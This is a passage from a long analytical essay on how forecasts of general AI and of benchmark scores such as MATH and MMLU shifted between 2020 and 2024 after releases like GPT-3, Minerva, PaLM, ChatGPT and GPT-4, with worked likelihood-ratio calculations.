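Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the same discussion, had a median of about 2032, more than twenty years earlier, though both had seen GPT-3. Cotra traced such disagreements largely to "horizon length", which is roughly how much a model has to do before it can get feedback on its performance. If a transformative AI needs feedback only on the next word or so, as GPT-3 did, training it takes far less computation than if it needs feedback on projects that last months. An intern at Open Philanthropy had already added a "scaled up GPT-3" option to Cotra's model, which gave a median of 2040 with the other assumptions unchanged.

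Two years after the report, Cotra's own median had moved ten years earlier, to about 2040. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, a likelihood ratio of about 3. The three main reasons were that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, that Cotra now set a lower bar for what would count as transformative, and that Cotra took more seriously the idea that training with a short horizon might be enough. At least part of the revision therefore came from rethinking the problem rather than from what AI systems had done since 2020.

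Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, has the better baseline because he wrote down a forecast in 2015, giving general AI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. In August 2020, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) moved these dates to 2035 and 2045 and left the 90% date at 2070. Irpan based the size of the change on gut feeling and had made it before people started experimenting with GPT-3, which only prompted the post. His reasons were better research tools, progress in learning from unlabeled data and a larger role for computing power. Someone who saw only the post's date would probably have attributed the whole change to GPT-3.

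Over five years, Irpan's median came forward by five years and the 10% date by ten. This was a sensible response to a surprise, because GPT-3 and the work before it made an early arrival more plausible but gave little evidence about whether the remaining problems would take 20 years or 40. Irpan's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024) brought the 10% date forward to 2028 but left the median at 2045, so a record of medians alone would show no revision that year.

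Other people reacted much more strongly, or hardly at all. After GPT-3, the blogger phylliidadev expected general AI within one to three years, but later admitted in *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) to having been naive to think GPT-3 was most of the way there. On 1 September 2020, the combined forecasts in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), on the forum LessWrong, had a median of June 2047 for human-level AI. One contributor had made a forecast after reading an article about GPT-3, but relied mainly on the rule that things have an even chance of lasting as long again as they already have. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name, that gives another 64 years.

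In the weeks when the Metaculus median was 2032 for AI that could do four fairly modest tasks, the median on LessWrong, where people were inclined toward short timelines, was 2047 for human-level AI. The difference in definitions would explain a gap of about that size, which suggests that 2032 was not an extreme forecast. By October 2021, the Metaculus median for the easier target had reached 2047.

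### What happened next

The Metaculus date began moving earlier around the end of 2021, and by 2025 the weak question had 1,663 forecasters and a median of May 2027. Later forecasts are not outcomes, and the date has since slipped to 2028, but the early date forecast in 2020 now looks much better than the later one forecast in 2021. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than three years after the GPT-3 paper. Forecasters who took its absence in 2021 as a sign of slow progress had misread a gap between releases, although they could not easily have known this at the time. Irpan (2024) recalled that by 2020 the case for scaling, the view that larger models trained with more computation would keep getting better, had not won but deserved attention. Progress in language models over the next few years largely supported that view.

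Cotra's report was too cautious for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the report's projections of spending and hardware prices were close to what happened, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra assumed. Over five years, that is a factor of 243 rather than 4. Cotra had noted at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought. She could have learned little about it from GPT-3, because most of GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 came from size.

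## Minerva and the forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can be checked much sooner than forecasts of general AI, which may take decades to resolve. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest with prizes for predicting the best scores AI systems would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Google's language model Minerva far exceeded one of the first-year forecasts, and the forecasters then had three more years of scores to predict.

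### The contest

Steinhardt had helped create MATH, one of the benchmarks. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can mark. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model got 6.9% on the full test. Scores rose so slowly with model size that, on the existing trend, a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The contest also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects at levels from high school to professional exams. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

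Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. For each benchmark and date, they entered a probability distribution over possible scores, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe. The payment was modest, at $5,000 per benchmark, or about $80 per person over all four dates. The interface also limited how wide some distributions could be, so participants could not always express as much uncertainty as they wanted.

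The crowd predicted MATH scores of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought these numbers were surprisingly high, as did Eli Lifland, a participant who published his own lower forecasts.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Position in the crowd's distribution |
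|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside, toward the top |
| Resistance to fooling | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside, toward the bottom |

If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The number of misses alone is therefore only moderate evidence of overconfidence, but the MATH score was also far outside its interval and nearly matched the forecast for 2025.

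Google published Minerva's MATH result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even that error would have depended partly on which results had been published. The Minerva paper reports that a model OpenAI had already released to the public scored 19.1% when Google's researchers tested it. A record score can stay the same for a year while the systems that could beat it improve, and then jump when someone runs the test.

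### Where the jump came from

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's general language model, on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, with the formulas kept intact. They gave Minerva four worked examples before each problem, and it then wrote out its own solution step by step. They also used majority voting, in which the largest version attempted each problem 64 times and the most common final answer counted. Voting helps because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers tend to split the vote.

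The largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. The extra training raised this to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%. Size mattered less than the extra training. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM with 14.1%, without voting, though it was about one-sixtieth as large.

The 2021 warning about model size was therefore more accurate than the headline score suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that researchers would need better methods. They could not know how soon researchers would find them. In their tests, models that wrote out their steps did worse than models that answered immediately.

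Minerva's score also seems to reflect real ability. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training data for 100 problems that a mid-sized Minerva had solved with high agreement and found none. When they reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, accuracy did not clearly fall. However, they found that about 8% of that model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems.

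The small prizes and awkward interface may explain some of the miss, but probably not much of it. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with a tool that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Lifland thought it 90% likely that Minerva's score would have been above his own 95th percentile even with a better interface.

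Forecasters did, however, have a reason to expect a jump like this. A commenter on Steinhardt's review pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Researchers had tried very few methods on MATH by 2021, so a forecaster could have kept a low median and still given a large jump more than a tiny chance.

### The second year

By mid-July 2022, the Hypermind crowd had raised its median forecast for the MATH score in June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 74% in response to *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). That question opened on 4 July, after Minerva, so only the Hypermind figures compare earlier and later forecasts for the same question on the same platform.

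Steinhardt's own forecast was 73%. His research group had spent an hour estimating the score in several ways. If scores kept rising at the pace of the previous 16 months, they would reach about 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big jump, so the group assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. Listing likely improvements to Minerva also gave about 71%, and Steinhardt then raised his forecast slightly toward the Metaculus forecast.

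The score was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had further training on mathematics. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) placed this at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The researchers who achieved this score also had a better method for choosing among the model's solutions, but the contest disallowed it because of its training data. With that method, the score would have been near 80%, and all three medians would have been too low.

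GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%, and Metaculus's forecast was slightly higher. Hypermind's median was 72.5%. Steinhardt had called that too low at the time, because using Minerva for the 19 science and mathematics subjects and DeepMind's Chinchilla for the other 38 would already give about 74.2%. Hypermind's median was 13.9 points too low, a larger error than its 10.4-point miss the year before.

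Some of Hypermind's caution may have come from stale forecasts. A participant asked Steinhardt whether the second-year figures still included predictions from 2021. The participant also suspected that displaying the current record next to the question had drawn less-informed forecasters toward that record. The participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

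A larger tournament shows a similar split between groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast the best MATH score in 2024. In the opening stage, around the time Minerva appeared, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They then raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the forecasts were still too low. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes a 9.3% chance on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, while the experts gave them 21.4% and 25%.

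Even Metaculus corrected too little for the later years. In July 2022 its median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, but the question in Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024, six months earlier. Metaculus had expected 12% of the problems to remain unsolved in June 2025, and at most 5.2% did. This underestimation did not continue on every benchmark. Epoch AI's later survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most tests.

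### One revision worked through

Most of Hypermind's revision for June 2023, from 21% to 64.1%, required no change of view about the pace of progress. In 2021 the crowd had expected the score to rise by 8.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023, from 12.7% to 21%. Adding the same 8.3 points to Minerva's score gives

50.3 + 8.3 = 58.6%.

The crowd raised its forecast of the year's gain by 5.5 points, from 8.3 to 13.8. The actual gain was 19.3 points, so on this measure the increase was exactly half of what an accurate forecast required.

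Percentage points are an awkward unit here, because a score cannot pass 100% and ten points are not equally hard to gain everywhere on the scale. An alternative is to compare right answers with wrong ones. The 2021 forecasts went from 12.7 right for every 87.3 wrong to 21 for every 79, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.83. Minerva's ratio was 50.3 to 49.7, or 1.01. Multiplying this by 1.83 gives 1.85, which corresponds to a score of

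1.85 / 2.85 ≈ 65%.

That nearly matches the crowd's new forecast of 64.1%. On this scale, the Hypermind forecasters took Minerva's score as the new starting point but kept their expected rate of progress unchanged. The actual ratio grew by a factor of 2.26, while Metaculus' forecast of 74% implied a factor of 2.81. Hypermind therefore corrected too little on either scale and Metaculus slightly too much, at least for MATH in the first year after the miss.

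Hypermind's forecast may have been reasonable at the time. A result 5.5 points above the median is unremarkable, and it fell within the crowd's range. The MMLU forecast is better evidence of a mistake, since it was below a score that two existing models could have reached together.

### From one benchmark to general AI

The crowd had expected MATH scores to take nearly four years to pass 50%, but they took about ten months. Some readers of Steinhardt's results argued that, since forecasters had underestimated progress, general AI would also come sooner than expected. They may be right, but the error on this benchmark is little evidence of how much sooner. A forecaster who concluded from it that all of AI was moving more than four times as fast as expected would cut a median for general AI from 20 years away to less than five.

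One reason is that Minerva's methods suited MATH especially well. The extra training added 24.8 points to the largest model's score there, but only 2.3 points, from 56.5% to 58.8%, on GSM8K, a benchmark of easier mathematical word problems. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, and a model doesn't produce these when it writes a business plan or runs an experiment. A forecaster should expect some of the gain to carry over to other tasks, but less to tasks that differ more from competition problems. Metaculus forecasters seem to have reasoned this way even within mathematics, since their forecast for an Olympiad gold medal moved only from about ten years away to seven.

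A likelihood ratio gives a rough estimate of this effect. Take again the forecaster who gives fast progress a 30% probability, and suppose that a jump like Minerva's had a 6% chance if progress was fast and a 4% chance if it was slow. These two chances are invented. Both are low because the jump surprised almost everyone, and they are close because a company could decide to train a model on mathematics in either case. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds of fast progress rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of 39%. With the same yearly chances of general AI as before, 10% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, the median forecast for its arrival moves from about 20 years away to about 17. A forecaster who thought the jump was three times as likely under fast progress should move further, but would need a reason for that higher ratio beyond the size of the surprise.

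Judging forecasters' bias from MATH alone would also be a mistake. In the same contest, image classifiers' resistance to deliberate attempts to fool them improved more slowly than forecasters expected. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *more* progress than occurred. MATH and MMLU are probably more relevant to general AI than many of those questions, so they deserve more weight. But anyone who chose them because they produced the largest surprises would overestimate how wrong forecasters usually are.

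## From PaLM to GPT-4 on Metaculus, 2022 to 2023

The dates on both Metaculus AGI questions were also getting earlier while forecasters were revising their benchmark forecasts after Minerva. According to The Decoder, over the year to spring 2023 the weak question moved from October 2042 to January 2026 and the strong question from mid-2057 to October 2031. During that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes ChatGPT as the event that made many people shorten their estimates, but most of the fall on the weak question happened before ChatGPT's release.

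### Two falls in the spring of 2022

Three results appeared within about nine days in late March and early April 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that laboratories had been training language models inefficiently, and that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same amount of computation. Google announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a much improved image generator. The weak median fell from about 2042 to 2036 by 12 April and 2033 by 18 April, roughly the low it had reached in 2020.

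The table collects readings that people noted down at the time.

| Reading | Weak question | Strong question | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year before spring 2023 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 | – |
| Shortly before Gato | June 2033 | – | – |
| After Gato | January 2027 | – | Gato, 12 May |
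| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | – |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | – | Minerva, 30 June |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | ChatGPT, 30 November |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | GPT-4, 14 March |

Several of the weak readings come from a blogger who occasionally checked the question and listed the dates in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). On 19 April the median moved from November to June 2032 in less than three hours, and by the next morning it had reached February. Differences of a few months between readings therefore mean very little.

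The second fall followed DeepMind's Gato, which *A Generalist Agent* describes as a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* reported that the weak median had dropped from June 2033 to January 2027. Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and its developers admitted that it was not an expert at any of its 604 tasks.

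Gato was only slight evidence of how capable AI would become, but it bore directly on the wording of the weak question. RyanCarey had commented on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* in April that the four required tasks were already almost solved. If so, the main thing missing was a single system that could do them all, and Gato was a step toward one. A forecaster could therefore reasonably move a lot on this question while hardly changing their view of AI in general. Even so, the crowd seems to have moved too far at first. If the low of January 2027 came in May, as seems likely, forecasters had reversed about two years of the six-and-a-half-year shift by 19 June.

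Minerva had no visible effect. The median was 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July, three days after Google published the MATH result. This is surprising, because one of the four tasks is the mathematics section of the SAT, and in April the median had fallen by several years within a few days. Forecasters may have thought that the SAT task was nearly done anyway, in which case the date would depend on the Atari game.

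### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the best readings for this. On 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the median was 2028 on the weak question and 2040 on the strong one. The weak question's median had by then moved about 14 years earlier, roughly 85% of the nearly 17-year drop it would reach by spring 2023. The strong question's median had moved about 17 years earlier, two thirds of its nearly 26-year drop.

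These shares make the later part of the fall look smaller than it was, because distant dates move easily. Raising a constant yearly chance of general AI from 2% to 3% brings the median more than eleven years closer. Raising it from 10% to 11% brings it less than one year closer. Converting each median to the yearly chance that would produce it gives a fairer comparison:

| Reading | Weak: years away | Weak: chance per year | Strong: years away | Strong: chance per year |
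|---|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2022 | 20.5 | 3.3% | 35 | 1.9% |
| 31 October 2022 | about 6 | 11% | about 18 | 3.8% |
| Spring 2023 | 2.8 | 22% | 8.5 | 7.8% |

Most of the reduction in years came before ChatGPT on both questions, but the yearly chance on the strong question doubled both in the six months before ChatGPT and in the five months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. On the weak question, the yearly chance more than tripled in the first period and doubled in the second.

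It is hard to divide the later change between the two releases. On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT came out, the weak median was October 2027, two to fourteen months earlier than the median at the end of October. The blogger who recorded it thought ChatGPT had moved the date little, if at all, though people may have needed more than nine days to see what it could do. By 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Chris_Leong put the weak median a little over two years away and the strong one about ten. The Decoder's figures from about the same time are somewhat later for the weak question and somewhat earlier for the strong one, which again suggests an uncertainty of perhaps a year either way.

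### Did the fall begin in December 2021?

In the discussion under Chris_Leong's post, gwern placed the turning point on the strong question around December 2021, before any of these releases. Another reader, dsj, suggested chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as a possible cause. The technique began to attract attention around that time. But dsj also noticed that some forecasts made in early 2022 were for later dates than those made in late 2021, and preferred to describe the whole record as one very steep revision in early 2022 with little change since.

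The dated readings support dsj on when the fall began. If The Decoder's starting point is right, the strong median was still 2057 about a year before spring 2023, and it was 2045 on 20 April 2022. Most of that drop probably happened in the same few weeks as the drop on the weak question. But the strong median fell another eight or nine years between October 2022 and spring 2023, so the readings do not support the idea that little changed afterward.

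The shift may have started earlier on the weak question, where the forecast moved from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2042 before the April results. That five-year drop could reflect chain-of-thought prompting, a few new forecasters or nothing in particular. It is a small part of the 21-year drop between the 2021 peak and January 2026.

### Sixty newcomers in April

The forecast fell six years to 2036 as about 60 new forecasters joined the weak question within a few days, raising their total number by about 20%. The commenter basil.halperin found that the total had grown from 284 to 354 in a month and asked whether the fall might be just a composition effect.

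The newcomers could matter more than the 20% figure suggests, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. With 354 forecasters, the 25 or so most recent forecasts carry half the total weight. If the 60 newcomers had made the 60 most recent forecasts, they would have carried more than four fifths of it, and could have produced the whole fall to 2036 without anyone else changing their forecast. A few dozen existing forecasters could also have produced the fall by updating their forecasts that week, and the published median would have been the same.

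Newcomers' forecasts are still evidence about AI. As basil.halperin noted, in a real-money market it would not matter whether a price moved because old traders changed their minds or new ones arrived. But unlike Metaculus forecasters, traders who join in a panic lose money if they are wrong. AllAmericanBreakfast described the Metaculus question as a long-term forecast, without financial incentives, on a charged subject where a short timeline could signal group membership.

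Something besides PaLM may also have alarmed forecasters. In early April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, published a LessWrong post giving up most hope of preventing this. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. The post contained almost nothing new about timelines, so anyone who changed their forecast because of it was responding to its tone.

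Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also doubted that the April results justified the size of the move. The results had cut the forecast time remaining from about 20 years to 10, but he counted four or five equally exciting results in the past decade. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow hypothesis, going from 20 years to 10 means raising the probability of fast progress from about 30% to 68%, which requires a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. Results that appear every two years or so seem unlikely to be five times as probable under fast progress as under slow. Three of them in nine days is more unusual, but companies often announce results close together for reasons unrelated to the pace of research.

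The mix of forecasters mattered even more over the following year. The weak question had 747 forecasters by spring 2023, more than twice as many as in April 2022. Under the weighting formula, the median of January 2026 depended almost entirely on people who had joined or updated their forecasts since April 2022. It is unknown how many of them were earlier forecasters who had updated.

### Forecasters with better records

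If newcomers had caused the fall, forecasters with long records should have kept much later dates. One Metaculus question allows a partial check. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give for AGI, and the answer was June 2030. Two days later, the whole crowd's median on the weak AGI question was March 2029. The top forecasters' date probably also refers to weak AGI, because the question about them opened in July 2020, a month before the strong question existed. If so, they expected AGI only about fifteen months later than the crowd as a whole, and the early date in summer 2022 did not depend on inexperienced users.

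This is a single reading, so it cannot show how far the top forecasters had moved, but the 81 people who tried to predict it expected a later date. When the question closed on 26 April, before Gato appeared, their median was May 2035, with a quarter of the probability before May 2031. Some of their forecasts may already have been out of date when it closed.

Superforecasters, who also have good records, gave much later dates than the Metaculus crowd. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 when they stopped updating on 31 October 2022. The tournament's experts, from AI and other fields, gave 2046. According to Hadshar, the tournament's criteria were harder than those of the weak Metaculus question and easier than those of the strong one. If superforecasters had agreed with the Metaculus crowd, their date should have fallen between 2028 and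 2040. A strong record on politics and economics evidently doesn't determine someone's views on AI, and the Metaculus users who choose to forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than most superforecasters. 80,000 Hours suspects the same selection effect.

### Samotsvety changes its forecast

Samotsvety, the group that Steinhardt had paid for a forecast of MATH scores, falls between these two. Its members have strong records, mainly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and many have spent time studying AI risk. In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) published the combined forecasts of eleven members, which put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual forecasts for the 20-year period ranged from 10% to 70%.

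On 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, eight members of Samotsvety met to forecast again. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041. In September 2022, the group had given about the same probability for AGI by 2042 as it now gave for 2030. If we assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, the September forecasts imply a median of roughly 2060, so the median moved about 20 years closer in four and a half months. Nearly the same people took part both times, so newcomers can't explain the shift.

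But the definition of AGI had changed. In September it meant AI that transforms the economy, or the world in some other way, about as profoundly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor would. In January it meant a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge, who may consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human participants. The group asked its members to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

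A system could pass such a test long before AI can do everyone's job, so the January definition should give earlier dates even if nobody changed their mind. This effect can be large. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a system that passes an adversarial Turing test and three other tests, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under essentially the definition Samotsvety had used in September. Samotsvety treated its two sets of numbers as comparable and called the September ones "a bit lower", but the change of definition might account for most of the difference.

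Samotsvety gave three reasons for the change. Members had had more time to work through the arguments, including the risk that they were mostly hearing one side. They relied less on general rules about how long inventions take and more on picturing progress year by year, allowing for a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems, had seen what other people were building with them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing a new investment of billions in OpenAI. Only the last reason involves a response to news, and Samotsvety didn't attribute it to any particular system.

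Epoch AI, which had asked for the update, thought the second reason was a large factor. Two models in its review show how much it could matter. One is based on how long the field has gone without success and gives an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while Cotra's biological model gives 47%. A forecaster who trusted both equally would average them to 29%. If that forecaster came to trust only Cotra's model, the forecast would rise to 47% even if no AI system had done anything new.

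The Samotsvety co-founder who wrote up the September forecasts personally gave Metaculus's views on AI little weight, because the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions and accepts forecasts from anyone with an account. Yet the group's January figures nearly matched Metaculus's forecasts on the strong question, which Epoch AI recorded on 11 October 2022 as 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 83% by 2100. The definitions differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it does show that careful forecasters could reach dates like those Metaculus gave in October. By spring 2023 the Metaculus median was about ten years earlier than Samotsvety's.

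### Should forecasters have expected GPT-4?

One objection to the 2023 revisions is that GPT-4 was no surprise. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post reported often seeing the argument that people who followed the field had used GPT-3 three years earlier and should have expected its successors. By this reasoning, they should have fully revised their forecasts in 2020, and the release of GPT-4 should have changed little.

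The same reader replied that most people couldn't judge the systems until they could use them. Before that, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. Only direct access let people distinguish GPT-4, which works, from IBM's heavily promoted Watson, which in the reader's view did not.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this reply has some force. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% probability, and thinks a truly capable chatbot has a 60% chance of existing by now if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Companies like to announce breakthroughs, so the forecaster expects an impressive announcement 90% of the time if the chatbot is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. The chance of an announcement is then

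0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% under fast progress,

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% under slow progress.

The announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 32%. Trying the chatbot and finding that it works has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 56%. With the yearly chances used before, the median moves from 20 years away to 12. Nearly all of that change comes from using the system rather than reading about it.

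But public access explains little of what happened on Metaculus in 2022. Google and DeepMind did not let the public use PaLM, Chinchilla or Gato that year, so forecasters who changed their forecasts in April and May were responding to papers and to each other. Public access better explains the months after November, especially the second doubling on the strong question. Even then, it applies mainly to people who had not tried GPT-3, which anyone in a supported country could use after November 2021. People who had tried it had little reason to doubt that GPT-4 would come, so what they learned was how good it was.

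### To the end of 2024

The fall lasted much longer than the one in 2020. Around the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* was 11 December 2026, from 1,554 forecasters. This was eleven months later than the median in spring 2023, but about 21 months had passed, so the expected wait had shortened from 2.8 years to about two. Over roughly the same period, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) moved earlier again, from October 2031 to 4 April 2030, with 1,499 forecasters, nearly five times as many as in October 2022.

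The forecasts also became much narrower. The middle half of the strong forecast ran from 2032 to 2067 on 20 April 2022, according to figures posted in reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). By early 2025 it ran from October 2026 to April 2038, about a third as wide.

The strong median of 2030 was therefore earlier than the date by which the April 2022 crowd had given general AI a 25% chance of arriving. This doesn't show that the older forecast was badly wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 25% estimate can rise to 50% up to half the time if it falls to near zero the rest of the time.

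## ChatGPT and the surveys of AI researchers, 2022 to 2024

AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier around the time of ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, a few months before the release, and again from 5 to 24 October 2023, almost eleven months after it. Between the two surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. Because AI Impacts chose whom to invite, an influx of excited newcomers could not have moved these dates the way it could on Metaculus. But it drew a new sample each time, so the surveys don't track how individual researchers' forecasts changed.

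### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at those two conferences, at three others or in one journal, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

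The invitation to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to respond. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. More of the group offered money responded, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

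Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so the HLMI forecast comes from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, and the FAOL forecast from 202 and 774.

As in 2016, some respondents named years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and others gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed periods again produced later dates. In 2023, respondents given fixed periods put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those given fixed probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each version in both surveys, so the difference between versions affects the level of the forecast much more than it affects the change between surveys.

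Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, which rises smoothly from 0% toward 100%, to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves' values for each year. If one respondent's curve reaches 80% by 2040 and another's reaches 10%, their average for 2040 is 45%. The published median date is the year in which the average across all respondents reaches 50%, which may not be the date a typical respondent would give.

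### How far the dates moved

The table adds the 2016 survey, which used the same definitions, and converts the later dates into years from the survey.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 7 | 4 | −43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 38 | 24 | −37% |
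| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 28 | 14 | −50% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 142 | 93 | −35% |

The expected wait shrank by about the same proportion for FAOL and HLMI, even though the FAOL forecast moved by 48 years and the HLMI forecast by only 13. If we convert the HLMI medians into a constant yearly chance, that chance rises from 1.8% to 2.8%.

Researchers' views had changed much less between 2016 and 2022. The median date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, mostly because six years had passed. For FAOL the wait grew from 122 years to 142. Later surveys also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. This period included GPT-3, which may have moved the Metaculus forecast by many years in 2020. If GPT-3 had a similar effect on researchers, something had largely cancelled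 it by the summer of 2022.

The 2022 survey also came after PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato, and Google published Minerva's results during the survey. Yet the yearly chance of HLMI implied by researchers' forecasts in October 2023 was still below the chance of strong AGI implied by Metaculus forecasts a year earlier. HLMI should come later than strong AGI because it covers every task, but this stricter definition doesn't explain why researchers' implied chance rose by little more than half between the surveys, while the Metaculus crowd's quadrupled in the year to spring 2023.

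### Thirteen years for HLMI, one year for the tasks

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the dates for these tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier. This seems odd, because the tasks are steps in a process whose end date researchers moved thirteen years earlier.

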